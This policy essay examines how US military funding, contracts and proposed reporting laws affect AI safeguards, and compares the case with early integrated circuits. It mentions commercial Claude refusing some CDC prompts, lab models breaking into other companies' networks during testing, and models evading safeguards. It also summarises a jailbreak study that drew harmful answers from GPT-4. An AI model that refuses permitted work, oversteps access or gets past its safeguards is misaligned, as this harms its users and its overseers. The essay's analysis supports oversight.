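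The Army and Navy helped fund research on a problem closer to AI safety. An attacker can make an image model misidentify objects by putting a small printed patch in the camera's view. In 2022 Chong Xiang and colleagues published PatchCleanser, a defense that covers different parts of an image in turn and compares the model's answers. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, it identified 83.9% of ordinary images correctly. For 62.1% of images, the researchers could prove that no patch covering 2% of the picture would change the correct answer. This defense is useful for a drone's camera, but more than a third of the test images had no such guarantee.

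DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 68%. In the semifinal a year earlier, which used different tasks, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supported the competition, so they saw the results directly.

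Defense money has also helped researchers find weaknesses in commercial chatbots. DARPA and the Army helped fund a 2023 study by Andy Zou and colleagues on text that bypasses models' safeguards. The attacks drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on about 47% of test requests and from Claude 2 on about 2%. The researchers told the companies about the attacks before publishing, which gave the companies a chance to respond.

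This military-funded research clearly produced knowledge that civilian developers can use, but whether it made a frontier model safer is harder to show. The helicopter proof concerned ordinary software, and no one has a comparable proof that a language model will refuse a dangerous request. The labs also spend heavily on their own safety research. Some of these results might have appeared without military funding, although a company would have had little commercial reason to pay people to attack a robot helicopter's software.

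### Risk forecasts by the labs

The 2025 contracts call for the labs to help warn the department about future AI through "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to contract language reproduced by the AI Now Institute. The contracts state that the labs know what the next wave of models will bring, and that their forecasts could help the department "avoid strategic surprise". For example, a warning that next year's model will be much better at hacking could give the military time to strengthen its networks.

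This could also improve safeguards if the labs had to study dangers they would otherwise ignore. But the released terms don't require a lab to delay a model or add a protection because of its own forecast, and no forecast appears to be public.

The institute's Heidy Khlaaf objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She prefers independent assessment, and she questions whether the labs are fit for the task after their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Her objection is strong if the department uses the forecasts to decide whether a product is safe, but weaker if officials check them and treat them as one source among several, because the labs know things about unreleased models that outsiders can't.

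Fear of losing defense business can make a lab more cautious as well as more compliant, because it gives the lab a reason to look careful. This may be why companies pitched the White House the safety ideas that Tucker described.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using the Defense Department's buying power more directly through the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. The bill would apply mainly to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, according to Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to issue the detailed rules.

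Under the bill, those companies would have to:

- describe their security practices and who has access to their models' weights and training
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own without a prompt
- report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- report material vulnerabilities or concerning model behavior within seven days of finding that the issue is material
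- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete

These duties would reach further into a lab than most defense contract terms do, because they cover the company's conduct as well as the product it delivers. A lab that had to certify its records four times a year would need staff to keep them. If it found dangerous behavior in a model it also sold to hospitals, it would have to investigate, and the hospitals could benefit from any fix.

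The bill has some weak points. The seven-day period starts only when an issue is found to be material, so a company might delay by debating whether it is. The accompanying security guidance would be voluntary, so a lab could accurately report poor security and still comply. The reports would go to the department, and a hospital might never see them. The 2025 agreements all exceed the $100 million threshold if their $200 million ceilings count, but perhaps not if only actual spending does. A lab that sells through an integrator might fall outside the rules.

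The bill does not appear to have received its own vote, but its ideas could still become law through the annual defense authorization act. According to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks worked on bipartisan language for that act that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats. The 2027 act was still a bill on December 8, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

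Congress has considered safeguards of varying strength. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would have the department issue guidance on insider threats but explicitly makes adoption voluntary for contractors. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a House proposal that would let military and contractor staff report when an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or becomes much less effective.

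Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), went further. It went to the Armed Services Committee on June 2 and contained the 72-hour and seven-day reporting deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It would also have barred most autonomous lethal systems. The October bill, which had a Republican partner, kept the deadlines, but Vincent's account mentions no limits on weapons. The comparison suggests that security rules for defense AI can attract support that limits on use cannot, though two bills can't establish a pattern.

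### Why demand affects safeguards differently

A buyer has the strongest reason to pay for a safeguard that protects the buyer itself. The department loses secrets if an enemy steals a model, and its troops may die if a targeting aid fails. The department has less reason to insist on limits that mainly protect other people.

| Safeguard or limit | Who suffers most directly if it fails | Likely effect of defense demand |
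|---|---|---|
| Security of weights and networks | The military and the lab | Stronger |
| Reliability on missions | Troops and nearby civilians | Stronger if the buyer tests for it |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | The military | Stronger if the buyer tests for it, but crude removal of refusals can weaken it |
| Refusals meant for anonymous users | The public | Weaker in military versions |
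| Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | People under surveillance and civilians in war | Weaker |

The law and officers' own standards can outweigh this tendency. Commanders have legal and moral reasons to protect civilians, and they know that killing civilians by mistake can turn a population against them. A department in a hurry may also neglect safeguards that protect its own troops. Reliability is the least certain row in the table, because the January 2026 strategy memo mainly rewards speed.

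The government can also use the same power to strengthen or weaken safeguards. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes how the Biden administration used the act in January 2024 to make AI companies report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the underlying order a year later. In February 2026 Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the same law to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. A lab that depends on the government is more responsive to it, so the effect on safety depends on what the government asks for.

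### Do military changes reach the civilian product?

Policy changes can directly affect civilian customers. OpenAI revised its general usage policy in 2024, and Google's 2025 principles covered the whole company. Anthropic instead wrote separate terms for its military customers, so loosening those terms did not change its contracts with civilian customers such as hospitals. The General Services Administration's draft clause would extend "any lawful use" to civilian agencies, but not to private buyers.

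There is much less evidence that military work has weakened the models themselves. Claude Gov entered service in March 2025 with fewer refusals, but commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that same year. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about five months after the July 2025 agreements, answered very few of the veterans' questions in FitzGerald and colleagues' study. That result would be surprising if military demand had made OpenAI's public models much more permissive about violence.

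These examples don't rule out smaller changes. A lab could reuse training data from a military version, or its staff could gradually become more comfortable with requests they once blocked. A better test would be to send the same questions to the public models a lab released before and after its defense contract, and to models from labs without such contracts. This would help separate the effect of defense work from general trends in the industry. No published study appears to have done this.

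Improvements could spread too, unless classification keeps military testers' findings from the people who maintain the civilian model. Congress may also restrict the use of military data. Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures* reports that the Senate committee's defense bill would bar contractors from training commercial products on department information. The ban would protect military secrets and stop labs from gaining an unfair advantage, but it could also prevent a lab from using military test data to fix a weakness in the model it sells to hospitals.

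### What integrated circuits suggest

Defense buying has improved a commercial technology before. In the late 1950s, Autonetics was building the guidance system for the Minuteman missile and needed extremely reliable transistors. Fairchild Semiconductor's early transistors could fail when a loose particle inside the case short-circuited them. The historian Christophe Lécuyer describes how Autonetics pushed Fairchild to test its products more thoroughly and improve its manufacturing. Fairchild developed the planar process, which left a protective layer of oxide over the sensitive parts of the chip. It also sold planar transistors to other customers, and the process became the basis for commercial integrated circuits.

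The US government bought nearly all the first integrated circuits, mainly for missiles and the Apollo program. Figures from the economist John Tilton show that the civilian market followed quickly.

| Year | Average price | Government share of US production |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

Military orders gave manufacturers the experience and income to improve a product that few other customers would buy at $50. They don't explain the whole fall in price, because companies were also competing for civilian customers by the mid-1960s.

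The closest parallel today is security. A lab that learns to protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service can use the same methods for its civilian models, as Fairchild used one process for both markets. Civilian models could also benefit from military work on reliability if the military paid for it and shared what it learned.

The comparison with transistors doesn't work for limits on how AI can be used. A missile engineer and a computer maker both wanted a transistor that didn't fail, but a military command and a hospital may want a model to respond in opposite ways to the same question about a pathogen. A lab can also sell each of them a different version, so the military's preferences need not improve or harm the hospital's product.

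The government also has less leverage as a buyer of AI than it had as a buyer of early chips. It was the whole market for integrated circuits in 1962, but its 2025 agreements with the larger AI labs were worth at most about 1% of each lab's annual revenue. It can still threaten to exclude a company, but that doesn't fund years of engineering as large orders did.

Chip buyers could also specify a maximum failure rate, test samples from each batch and reject the batch if too many failed. The Department of Defense has no comparable standard for language models.
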